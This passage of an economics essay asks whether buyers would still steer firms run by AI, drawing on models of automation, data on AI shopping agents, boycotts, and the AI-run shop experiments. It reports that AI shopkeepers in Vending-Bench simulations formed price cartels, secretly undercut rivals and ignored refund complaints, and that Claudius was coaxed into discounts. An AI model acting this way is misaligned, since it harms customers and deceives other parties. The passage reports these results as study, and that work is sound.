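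In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) describes how an economy might reach this state. He argues that a firm's growth depends critically on the earnings it keeps after paying wages, owners and taxes and replacing worn-out equipment. Competition therefore favours firms that pay out less. Wages fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines do all the work. Firms that pay profits to households lose ground to firms that have no effective owner or that belong to other firms. Households then have neither wages nor dividends to spend, and demand shrinks to the firms' own investment, which Pueyo says "would serve no purpose". Because firms buy their machines from other firms, they would in effect be selling to one another.

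Pueyo's thought experiment rests on two extreme assumptions, that politics places almost no limits on markets and that technology has advanced about as far as it can. Its weakest step concerns owners. A firm that promises dividends can raise money by selling shares to households, and might use it to outgrow a rival that relies on its own earnings. Owners with enforceable rights can also insist on being paid. Pueyo expects such payments to be unstable because people who live off firms they neither run nor understand would be in the position of parasites. He may be right about their bargaining position, but whether the law would keep protecting them is a political question that reasoning about competition cannot answer.

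It matters for h that the mechanism works even if AI systems want nothing for themselves. It requires only that the software reinvests and that the firms that reinvest most survive. Mises relied on bankruptcy to keep firms serving consumers, but in Pueyo's economy bankruptcy would remove the firms that still paid consumers.

### How households could lose their place as buyers

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose economic influence as their income from work disappears. Under what they call relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while AI-driven activity grows much faster than anything people buy. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

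The two-sector example can show the relative kind. If households keep buying their 100 units of goods while investors raise their order for computing from 50 units to 500, households still receive what they did before. But the economy now produces about 904 units of computing, of which only 38.5 units, or 4%, serve households. Even in goods, h falls from 92% to 55%, because data centres use up goods too.

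The example cannot show absolute disempowerment, because every sector in it can expand without limit. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI firms could outbid people for scarce land, energy and raw materials, driving up the price of food and heating. They add that suppliers might stop making goods that people need once people command too little of the economy to be worth serving. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could stay cheap. A firm selling that entertainment would have a high h even if its customers could hardly afford to eat, so h for one firm is a poor guide to how people are faring overall.

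Both outcomes depend on households losing income, and it may seem odd that firms would let this happen to their own customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they might. Their model describes competing firms whose workers also buy the sector's products. Proportions from one of their illustrations make the mechanism easy to follow. A worker earns 100 for a task that AI can do for 30, so automating it saves 70. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore costs the sector

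0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35

in lost sales. With seven equal firms, the firm that automated the task bears a seventh of that loss, or 5, and its rivals bear the other 30.

In the illustration, the cost of fitting AI into the next task also rises by 1 for every percentage point of tasks already automated. Automating a task saves a firm 70 and loses it 5 in sales, so each firm continues until the cost reaches 65, at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35%. All would earn more, and their workers would keep more of their wages. But a firm that holds back alone gives up the savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, so knowing about the trap does not help it escape. A monopolist would also stop at 35%, because the whole loss falls on it.

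In the model, more competition makes the firms automate further beyond the joint optimum and leaves their buyers with less to spend. This is a problem for the usual defence of consumer sovereignty, which relies on competition to keep firms obedient to buyers.

The model does not, however, show AI firms taking over as customers. In its basic version, the sector makes the same quantity of goods whoever does the work, and the price falls until all the goods sell. A growing share goes to buyers whose money does not come from the sector's wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat this outside demand as fixed and say little about who these buyers are. If they are shareholders or workers in other industries, h need not fall, although richer buyers may have replaced poorer ones.

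The result also depends on what happens to the money firms save. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. With the figures above, if owners spent half of their profits that way, each firm would still automate about 61% of its tasks, and the excess over 35% would disappear only as owners came close to spending all their profits on those products. The excess would disappear more easily if displaced workers found new jobs that paid as well as the old ones. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. The authors present their result as a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that it has already caused a crisis. They model one sector over one period with identical firms, and they argue that a fuller model would mostly make the problem look worse.

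They compare remedies for excess automation and find that a universal basic income would leave automation unchanged, because it adds the same amount to demand however many workers a firm lays off. They find that a tax on each automated task, set at 30 in this example, would bring the firms back to 35%. But a basic income could matter more than the tax for keeping people as the final buyers of what firms sell, because it would give households money to spend even after every firm was unstaffed.

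### Consumption and AI investment in US growth

The American economy of late 2026 still rests mainly on household spending. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported in November that a new estimate had raised it to 4.3%. In the first estimate, consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8%, investment in software at 9.6% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4% (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

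The last figure is the most striking, but it covers much less spending. Consumption makes up about 68% of GDP, so 3.8% growth in consumption adds roughly 2.6 percentage points to GDP growth, about three quarters of the original 3.4%. The equipment and software figures cover a hospital's new computers as well as AI data centres. Some of the investment also went abroad. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that imports of chips and other AI-related goods surged, which held growth down because GDP excludes what other countries produce.

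The balance may shift towards capital spending. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expected growth in the following year to rely increasingly on a boom in such spending, driven by AI, defence and restocking. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. Rainey wrote that data centres had squeezed out home building, which would be a small example of the competition for resources that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, blamed high mortgage rates. These figures show that most of the growth in final purchases comes from households for now, but they cannot resolve the dispute over investment because they don't show whom the new data centres will serve.

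### Who the customer is when an AI agent pays

Household spending is a weaker sign of human choice if software does the shopping. An AI shopping agent searches, compares or pays for goods on a person's behalf. Suppose Maria tells hers to order two litres of a particular brand of milk from the unstaffed grocer. The agent spends her money, and would have ordered a different brand if she had named one. Maria is still the customer, because the agent carried out her instruction as a neighbour running an errand would.

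Now suppose Maria asks the agent for a week's dinners for under $100. The money is still hers, and the basket would be different if she were a vegetarian. But she has no preference between two brands of rice, so the agent picks one. If the grocer then stocks more of that brand, it is responding to how the agent ranks rice. Maria has counterfactual control over whatever she specified, and the agent, or the company that built it, controls the rest.

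Both orders count fully towards h because h depends on whose money is spent, and a household pays for both. The difference between them affects what we can learn about human wants from the grocer's sales. A high h can therefore overstate human influence when agents make many of the choices, even if no assistant steers people towards sellers who pay it.

Rich families have long left the shopping to a cook, but there were many cooks, and they had different tastes. A shopping agent can make the same choice for everyone who uses it. Suppose a thousand shoppers don't care which of two brands of rice they get. If each picks up a packet without thinking, the brands will sell about equally. If all thousand use the same agent, one brand may sell a thousand packets and the other none. A defender could point out that Maria chose her agent and can drop it, and the shoppers have lost nothing they wanted.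 But whoever designs the ranking now decides which rice producer survives.

Sellers have begun to adapt to software buyers. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, reported by Digiday, 39% of senior marketing leaders had tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions made by machines, and 32% managed machines and agents as an audience separate from human customers. Sellers can also refuse to deal with an agent, as Amazon did when it blocked Meta's Muse agent from its site. A shopper who relies on Muse then has to use Amazon herself or switch to another agent.

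Some controls on shopping agents restore less choice than they seem to. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, but the cap doesn't control what the agent buys. Shoppers who review an order before payment can only accept or reject the products the agent has picked.

### How much buying people have delegated

Purchases that agents complete from start to finish are still rare. Digiday cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that they will account for $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports more than ten times that amount in a single day.

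Much larger figures also circulate, mostly because they measure something broader. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, expected AI tools to influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that people would spend online worldwide in the week of Thanksgiving, according to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). That is more than fifty times eMarketer's figure for a whole year. Part of the gap arises because Salesforce's figure is worldwide, but "influence" can also cover a shopper who asks a chatbot about kettles and then buys one herself. Adobe reported that AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday had risen by 91% in a year. This measure counts shoppers who click on links in AI tools, and Adobe did not give their visits as a share of the total, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026).

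Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) uses a stricter definition and counts only orders that an agent completes, including payment. Forter, which runs a network of online merchants, found 197 times as many of these orders over the long Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season. They averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Without the agents' share of all orders, this growth doesn't show whether such orders are common. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports a finding by the analytics company Quantum Metric that automated agents still placed far fewer orders than people did.

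Surveys differ widely on how willing people are to let AI agents buy things for them. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, a Salesforce executive said that about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to make a purchase, while one in five began their search in an AI tool. Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026) reports a survey by the marketing-software company Klaviyo in which 6% said they were comfortable using an agent to complete a purchase. PYMNTS also found that 6% would let an agent make a purchase on its own, although more than half would let one search and compare. But in a survey by the identity-software company Okta, 31% said they were very or rather likely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed, according to Digiday.

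The wording explains some of this spread. Okta offered degrees of likelihood, so people could agree without committing, and someone who has already picked the product may not mind skipping the review. Gartner asked about the purchase decision itself. In its January 2026 survey of 322 US consumers, reported by IT-Online, no more than 11% would let AI make that decision even for cheap things such as household supplies, while 31% would let it narrow the choices. But wording cannot explain all of the spread, since Klaviyo and Okta both asked about completing a purchase and got 6% and 31%. The companies also surveyed different people.

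Most of these questions concern who completes the purchase, which is weak evidence of who chose the product. A man who has a chatbot narrow five hundred kettles to three and then buys one himself has delegated more of the choice than Maria did when her agent bought the milk she had named, yet only Maria's order would appear in Forter's count. PYMNTS found that 45% of consumers who shop with AI had bought from a retailer they had never tried before, so AI tools may already be affecting which firms make sales, even when people complete the purchases themselves. The merchants in the same study could not fully connect visits from AI tools to completed purchases. The unstaffed grocer would have the same difficulty, because its records include what an agent ordered but not what the person had asked for.

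## Measuring how far purchases steer what a firm does

A firm can earn all its money from households and still do much as it likes. The unstaffed grocer's high human-demand share therefore shows only that buyers could be steering it, while the argument from competition assumes that it must follow them. Economists can measure how far firms must follow buyers in how much they produce, and have rougher evidence about the rest of what firms do.

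### How far output follows demand

When some people in a town give up ten loaves of bread a day, bakers usually cut output by fewer than ten, because the price falls and others buy a little more. Responsiveness, r, is the fraction of a change in demand that becomes a change in output.

The measure of how far purchases steer a firm depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases in response to the same rise. Demand elasticity is normally negative, because people buy less at higher prices, so the calculation uses its absolute value.

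Suppose a market trades Q units a day, some buyers give up one unit, and the price falls by a small fraction d. Producers cut output by supply elasticity × Q × d, and the remaining buyers take demand elasticity × Q × d more. The price settles where the cut in output equals the unit given up, less what the others now buy:

supply elasticity × Q × d = 1 − demand elasticity × Q × d

Rearranging gives Q × d = 1 / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity). Multiplying this by the supply elasticity gives the fall in output:

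r = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, r is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the town buys 1,000 loaves a day and some people give up 10, the price falls by 0.4%, bakers bake 8 fewer loaves, and other people buy 2 more.

The best-known estimates of this kind come from the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who wanted to know how much difference a person makes by giving up animal products. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik 2009) reproduces the figures from a draft of their book, so the published figures may differ.

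| If someone gives up | Total output falls by |
|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb |
| One egg | 0.91 egg |

These figures may be too low for judging lasting influence. A cattle farmer who bred her cows last year will sell the calves whatever happens to the price, but over ten years she can shrink the herd or leave the trade. Supply elasticity therefore rises with time, and so does r. If supply elasticity in the bread example grew from 2 to 20, r would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. A contributor to the online discussion *How much does consumption affect production?* could not tell whether the remaining long-run effects would raise or lower the estimate, and recommended assuming that eating one chicken fewer means about one fewer is produced. That assumption is reasonable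 where producers can expand or shrink at a steady cost, but less so where they compete for something scarce, such as land.

Consumer demand also affects suppliers whom consumers never meet. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism*, found that a large shift away from meat would significantly lower the price and production of corn, much of which farmers feed to animals. Mises's account of shops passing orders back along the supply chain is right about quantities. But an r of 0.91 for eggs is evidence only that buyers control how many eggs farms produce, not how farmers keep the hens.

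### From a whole market to one firm

A shopper who leaves the unstaffed grocer usually goes to another shop. The grocer loses everything she spent there, but the town still buys as much bread as before. Buyers can therefore strongly affect one firm's sales without having much effect on the industry, so an assessor has to decide whether to measure their influence on the firm or on the industry.

An assessor can calculate r for a single firm from its records. If customers want 100 more rye loaves a week and the grocer orders 80 more, its r for rye is 0.8. The assessor needs to know what customers wanted as well as what they bought, because sales figures miss demand for goods that were out of stock. If the firm is unstaffed, the assessor could also run a copy of its ordering software on altered sales figures and see what it orders, which nobody can do with a human manager. The result would be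 less reliable if the software could detect the test.

Quantities aside, a firm has more freedom the fewer customers it loses by treating them worse. The economist Abba Lerner proposed an index in 1934 that gives a sign of this:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. If a loaf sells for $2 and costs the grocer $1.60, the index is 0.2, because the 40-cent margin is a fifth of the price. Suppose the grocer sells 1,000 loaves and raises the price by 1%, or 2 cents. It gains about $20 on the loaves it still sells and loses 40 cents on each sale it misses, so 50 missed sales would cancel the gain. A grocer that maximises profit raises its price until the gain and loss match. An index of 0.2 therefore suggests that a 1% price rise would drive away 5% of its sales. At 0.5, the same rise would drive away only 2%. In general, the index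 equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for the firm's own product.

The index is easy to misread. Supplying another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so a software firm can have an index near 1 and still not recover its development costs. The index is undefined for the companion app's users, who pay nothing, but an assessor could calculate it for advertisers. Its link to lost customers does not hold if the firm does not maximise profit. *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, so its index on those cubes was negative, but not because of fierce competition.

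A wide margin lets a firm lose many customers before it makes a loss, but it also means that each lost sale reduces profit by more. The index shows how much room a firm has to disregard its buyers, but a firm that cares about profit may choose not to use that room.

Some evidence suggests that firms have gained market power. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average price charged by listed American firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016. This is equivalent to a rise in the Lerner index from about 0.17 to 0.38. Other economists have found a much smaller rise when they count marketing and management as costs that vary with output, so the size of the change is disputed.

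Buyers may stay with a firm they dislike because leaving is hard. Switching costs include learning a new system and losing stored records. Network effects make a service more valuable as more people use it, so someone who quits a messaging app on her own can no longer use it to reach the friends who stay.

Switching can be much harder for some users of a chatbot than for others. A campaigner quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* claimed that changing to another chatbot takes ten seconds and costs "essentially zero". That may be true for someone who uses one to tidy up emails. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of people who protested when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, found that some had built their work around it and others had come to see it as a unique companion. The companion app's users would be like the second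 group, and a rival app could not offer them the same character with the same memories.

Leaving also achieves little if the alternatives behave the same way. A commenter on the Bregman page objected that Anthropic, whose chatbot many boycotters were adopting, had agreed to let the US government use its systems for missile and cyber defence. A customer who objects to all military work would need a third supplier.

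### What a purchase cannot express

A buyer accepts or rejects a product and the firm's conduct together. Suppose a shopper learns that her grocer is leasing farmland and leaving it idle. She would give up $2 a week to stop dealing with such a firm, but the next shop is further away and would cost her $3 a week in time and fares. She stays, and her purchases look the same in the sales records as a satisfied customer's. This would be true even if a thousand shoppers felt as she does.

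She is also unusual in having heard about the leases. Most customers do not investigate the firms they buy from, and some prefer not to. Tomasik quotes Norwood and Lusk's conversations with 300 people in three American cities, a third of whom said they would rather not know how farmers raise their animals.

Buyers can respond to a firm's practice when products made with and without it are sold separately. Animal Charity Evaluators, building on work by Lusk, reports this kind of response to news coverage of Proposition 2, a California ballot measure on the confinement of farm animals. One more story in the *San Francisco Chronicle* raised weekly demand by about 2,100 cage-free eggs and 1,400 organic eggs, and lowered it by about 4,700 conventional eggs. The effect was in the expected direction but very small, since the conventional eggs people gave up were worth about $1,000 in a market where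 they spent $1.3 million a week on eggs. Buyers have no such choice about most of what a firm does. For example, grocers do not sell separate loaves of bread according to whether farmland was left idle.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave for another firm (exit) or tell the firm what to change (voice). When customers leave, the firm loses money without being told why. Customers who complain give the reason, but the firm can more easily ignore them if they have nowhere else to go. Hirschman also noted that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

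After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users influenced the company through voice. According to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the protests by announcing that the company would immediately revive the model for paying users. The company changed what it offered in the direction users wanted, which meets the standard of counterfactual control. But the users who got the model back were those who could take their subscriptions elsewhere. Protesters also made many requests that they could not have expressed through a purchase. The categories of request in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) include calls for people to stop portraying the model's users as addicted or delusional, and for institutions to recognise long-term bonds between humans and AI.

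Employees can also influence a firm, and they often know more about it than customers do. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes the response to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google used AI to analyse drone footage. After reports revealed the project in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned. By June, Google had announced that it would not renew the contract. Users of Google's search engine would have struggled to achieve this by switching to another one, because Google would not have known why they left. A firm with no employees cannot be influenced by staff petitions or resignations.

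A firm can also sign a contract that prevents it from responding to other customers' demands. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes a government contract that forbids suppliers from halting services because of a boycott. Customers who leave over such a contract can reduce the firm's income, but the firm cannot give them what they want without breaching its contract with another customer.

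### What firms do with profits, data and political reach

Discretion is what a firm can do with its profits, data or political reach without losing customers over it. A firm has some of this discretion because customers don't care what it does, and some because they don't know. A short calculation shows that a firm can have discretion even when customers know and object.

Suppose the grocer sells $50 million of food a year, has a Lerner index of 0.2, and keeps $1 million after all its costs. Its AI system spends $200,000 of this on lobbying for looser planning rules, which would be worth $500,000 to the firm, for a net gain of $300,000. Shoppers who object shop elsewhere. The grocer loses 20 cents of profit for every dollar they withdraw, so they would have to withdraw $1.5 million, or 3% of its sales, to cancel that gain. If only 1% of sales leave, the grocer still gains $200,000 and has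 no financial reason to stop.

Customers can find it harder to monitor a firm's research and use of data than its lobbying. The data-centre supplier might put its profits into processors designed for weapons or for medicine, and its customers would see the result only years later. The companion app might train a model on its users' conversations and sell that model to insurers. Its users might leave if they knew, so an assessor should ask both whether customers have left over a practice and whether they would leave if they knew about it. Customers who stay only because they don't know about a practice have no influence over it while it remains secret.

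A firm's money can also reach politics through the people it enriches. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political action committee that supports Donald Trump. Together they supplied almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) also reports $25 million for Leading the Future, a committee that campaigns for AI deregulation. These were personal donations, so they were not strictly an exercise of OpenAI's discretion. But shareholders of an unstaffed firm that pays dividends could donate in the same way, and the firm's customers would have no more say over those donations than ChatGPT's subscribers had over these.

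### Lost sales at Tesla

Boycotts are the obvious reply to the claim that buyers have no say over a firm's conduct. The best-measured recent case, though not an organised boycott, involved the carmaker Tesla. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022 and became increasingly partisan, while many of Tesla's customers were Democrats. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly registrations of new cars in each US county to estimate how many sales Tesla lost as a result.

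The researchers first compared counties with more and fewer Democratic voters before and after Musk bought Twitter. This comparison measures the size of his effect only if Tesla sales in the two kinds of county would otherwise have followed parallel trends. But sales were already diverging before October 2022, with the more Democratic counties pulling further ahead, and afterwards this trend reversed. The researchers therefore used two other methods. One extended the earlier trend as a straight line and measured how far sales fell below it. The other compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, assuming that each buyer Tesla lost bought one of those instead.

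Both methods produced similar estimates. Between October 2022 and April 2025, Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales in the United States, which is 40% to 45% of what it would otherwise have sold. Sales of competing electric and hybrid cars were 17% to 22% higher as a result. Most of the lost buyers therefore bought an electric or hybrid car from another company.

The estimate comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it may be too high. CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) objected that Tesla also had an ageing range, growing competition and a market in which many likely buyers already owned a Tesla, although it said the total sounded about right at first sight. Comparing counties removes any influence that affected Democratic and Republican areas equally. It may not remove the effect of likely buyers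 already owning a Tesla, because Democratic counties had bought more Teslas to begin with and may have run out of new customers sooner.

Even half the estimated loss would be a very large penalty, but for a long time the losses did not change the conduct that had provoked them. Both the losses and Musk's political activity grew over the period. He gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then led the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Buyers strongly affected Tesla's sales but had little visible effect on Musk's conduct, at least until the spring of 2025, when the data end. A defender of consumer sovereignty could reply that Musk had convictions and a fortune to spend on them, whereas an AI system built to maximise profit would have changed course much sooner. That is plausible for conduct that costs more in sales than it earns, but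 the reply doesn't cover profitable conduct, such as the grocer's lobbying.

### The campaign against ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, is closer to an ordinary boycott. Activists in their teens and twenties launched it in late January 2026. They objected to Brockman's donations and to a recruitment tool that US immigration authorities used, which was built on an OpenAI model. The protest grew after OpenAI agreed at the end of February to work with the US Department of War. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cited figures from the market-research company Sensor Tower that put US uninstalls of the app 295% higher on 28 February than the day before. According to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and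 132% higher in April.

The jump in uninstalls on 28 February is too sudden to be a coincidence, but its effect on OpenAI is hard to estimate. The published figures are percentages without the underlying counts. Some people who deleted the app may never have paid for it, and others may have kept using the website. Comparisons with the previous year also partly reflect growth in the number of users who could uninstall. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports an estimate by Similarweb, another data company, that US downloads of Claude in the week of the deal were about 20 times their January level. Similarweb warned that other causes may have contributed.

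The campaign's own numbers are even less reliable. It had 17,000 sign-ups in mid-February, according to Attack of the Fanboy. In early March, The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* put the campaign's claim at 2.5 million signatures, yet Everything-PR was still reporting 700,000 pledges in June. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* noted that nobody had independently verified the 700,000 figure, and a separate claim of 1.5 million included people who had only shared a message. If 700,000 people cancelled subscriptions at $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year. They would be fewer than one in a thousand of the nearly 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in December 2025.

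Altman later called the military deal "opportunistic and sloppy". This suggests that the anger reached him, but it came from the press and the public as well as from customers, and the customers' influence cannot be isolated using the uninstall figures. The boycott also cannot explain why OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, because it began after that. The sociologist Dana Fisher, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, said that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, although a large one can put pressure on it.

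One subscriber's cancellation shows how exit and voice can work together. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding when he learned of Brockman's donation. When he cancelled, a survey asked what the company could have done to keep him, and he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." Without the survey, OpenAI could have attributed his cancellation entirely to the coding, which was only one of his reasons.

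### What customers could make AI-run shops do

Anthropic's office shop gives the most direct evidence of how customers can influence a business run by software. Anthropic set it up in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. An AI model named Claudius chose stock, set prices and answered messages from customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The first trial lasted about a month.

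Customers changed a good deal of what Claudius did. One jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, and started a run of orders for metal objects. Another suggested taking orders in advance, and Claudius announced a service for this. Employees also talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

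Yet Claudius missed some obvious commercial signals. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the United States, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. In Mises's account, consumers direct firms by spending money, but in this shop persistent messages often worked better.

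People who talked to Claudius could easily change what it did, but buyers control a firm only if its conduct follows what they want as a group. Each discount pleased the person who had asked for it but reduced the money that paid for everyone's snacks. The shop lost money, and if it had gone bankrupt, its customers would have destroyed a business that many of them presumably wanted to keep.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better cost records, and a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Loss-making weeks still became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius, the agent running the shop,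 check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The people who improved the shop were therefore those who could rewrite its instructions, which most customers could not do.

Claudius's vote on what to call the new chief executive shows that a firm can be easy to sway without being under people's control. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius believed it. It then confused choosing a name with choosing a person, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The overseers had to take the post back. Because Claudius had accepted one person's word for what many others wanted, those others had no influence over the result.

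Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, so the shop is not an unstaffed firm. Its early sales are weak evidence of what shoppers want from it. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, says that some customers come out of curiosity about AI and that this curiosity will not sustain a three-year lease.

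Staff did much of the correcting of Mona, the AI manager of a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm. Willison (2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, which customers would have discovered when they ate the sandwiches if there had been no staff. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

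Simulated shops have produced the opposite problem. Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, and scores it on the money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals of early 2026, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. A later model, Opus 4.8, formed fewer price cartels and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

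These results bear on the premise that competition removes firms that depart from what buyers want. If owners choose software by its profits, they may pick the model that colludes, and buyers will find the same high price at every machine. But collusion between AI sellers can break down. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that in a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them, while Claude Opus 5 made similar agreements and secretly lowered its prices. Customers gain when sellers cheat on a cartel, but not when a seller ignores complaints that should lead to refunds, as Opus 5 also did. All of this happened in simulations, which show what the software attempts but not how real customers or the law would respond.

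For the unstaffed grocer, an assessor should therefore test the effects of money and messages separately. One copy of the ordering software could be given a month of sales in which hundreds of people buy more rye bread, and another could be given ordinary sales plus daily messages from one customer who wants rye. If only the messages change how much rye the software orders, the grocer is pliable, and its buyers do not control even which bread it stocks.

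## Whether wants created by producers are still the buyer's own

A firm can follow its customers' purchases exactly and still have created the wants behind them. Suppose the unstaffed grocer's AI system finds that its machines can bake spiced bread cheaply. It puts up posters around town, people start asking for spiced bread, and it bakes as many loaves as they ask for. The grocer's human-demand share is high because households pay for the bread, and its responsiveness is high because output follows their orders, even though the system chose the bread before anyone in town wanted it.

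A firm that decides what its buyers want could easily pass the test of counterfactual control. The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised two forms of this problem in books published nine years apart.

### The dependence effect

Galbraith's target in 1958 was the belief that a rich country should keep raising its output because people urgently need more goods. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, argued in four steps:

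1. Economists defend more production on the ground that it satisfies urgent wants.
2. A want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it.
3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that it satisfies.
4. Those wants are therefore not urgent, and they cannot justify the production that created them.

Galbraith described two ways production creates wants. One is emulation, as when a household buys a new car and the neighbours then want one too. The other is advertising. A later edition put American firms' spending on it at about $110 billion in 1987, though Galbraith allowed that not all of this went on creating wants. In support of step 2, he pointed out that nobody has to tell a hungry man he needs food. Only people who have met their physical needs are open to persuasion about what to want next.

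Galbraith accepted that even a strange want could justify production, such as a passion for silk shirts that demons gave a man every morning. But he doubted this justification if the man had bred the demons himself and making shirts stirred them up. He concluded only that economists can no longer assume people are better off when output is higher, because the extra output may just satisfy extra wants that came with it. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them.

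Step 2 is the weakest, as one of Galbraith's own illustrations shows. He imagined a kind man who begs passers-by for money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor keeps the beds full by knocking people down with his car. The injured pedestrians need the beds urgently even though the doctor created the need, so a created want can be as pressing as any other. But it would be absurd to say that the pedestrians are directing the hospital's expansion, when the doctor is. Galbraith meant the story as a criticism of the value placed on production, but it works better as an objection to claims about who directs production.

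### The revised sequence

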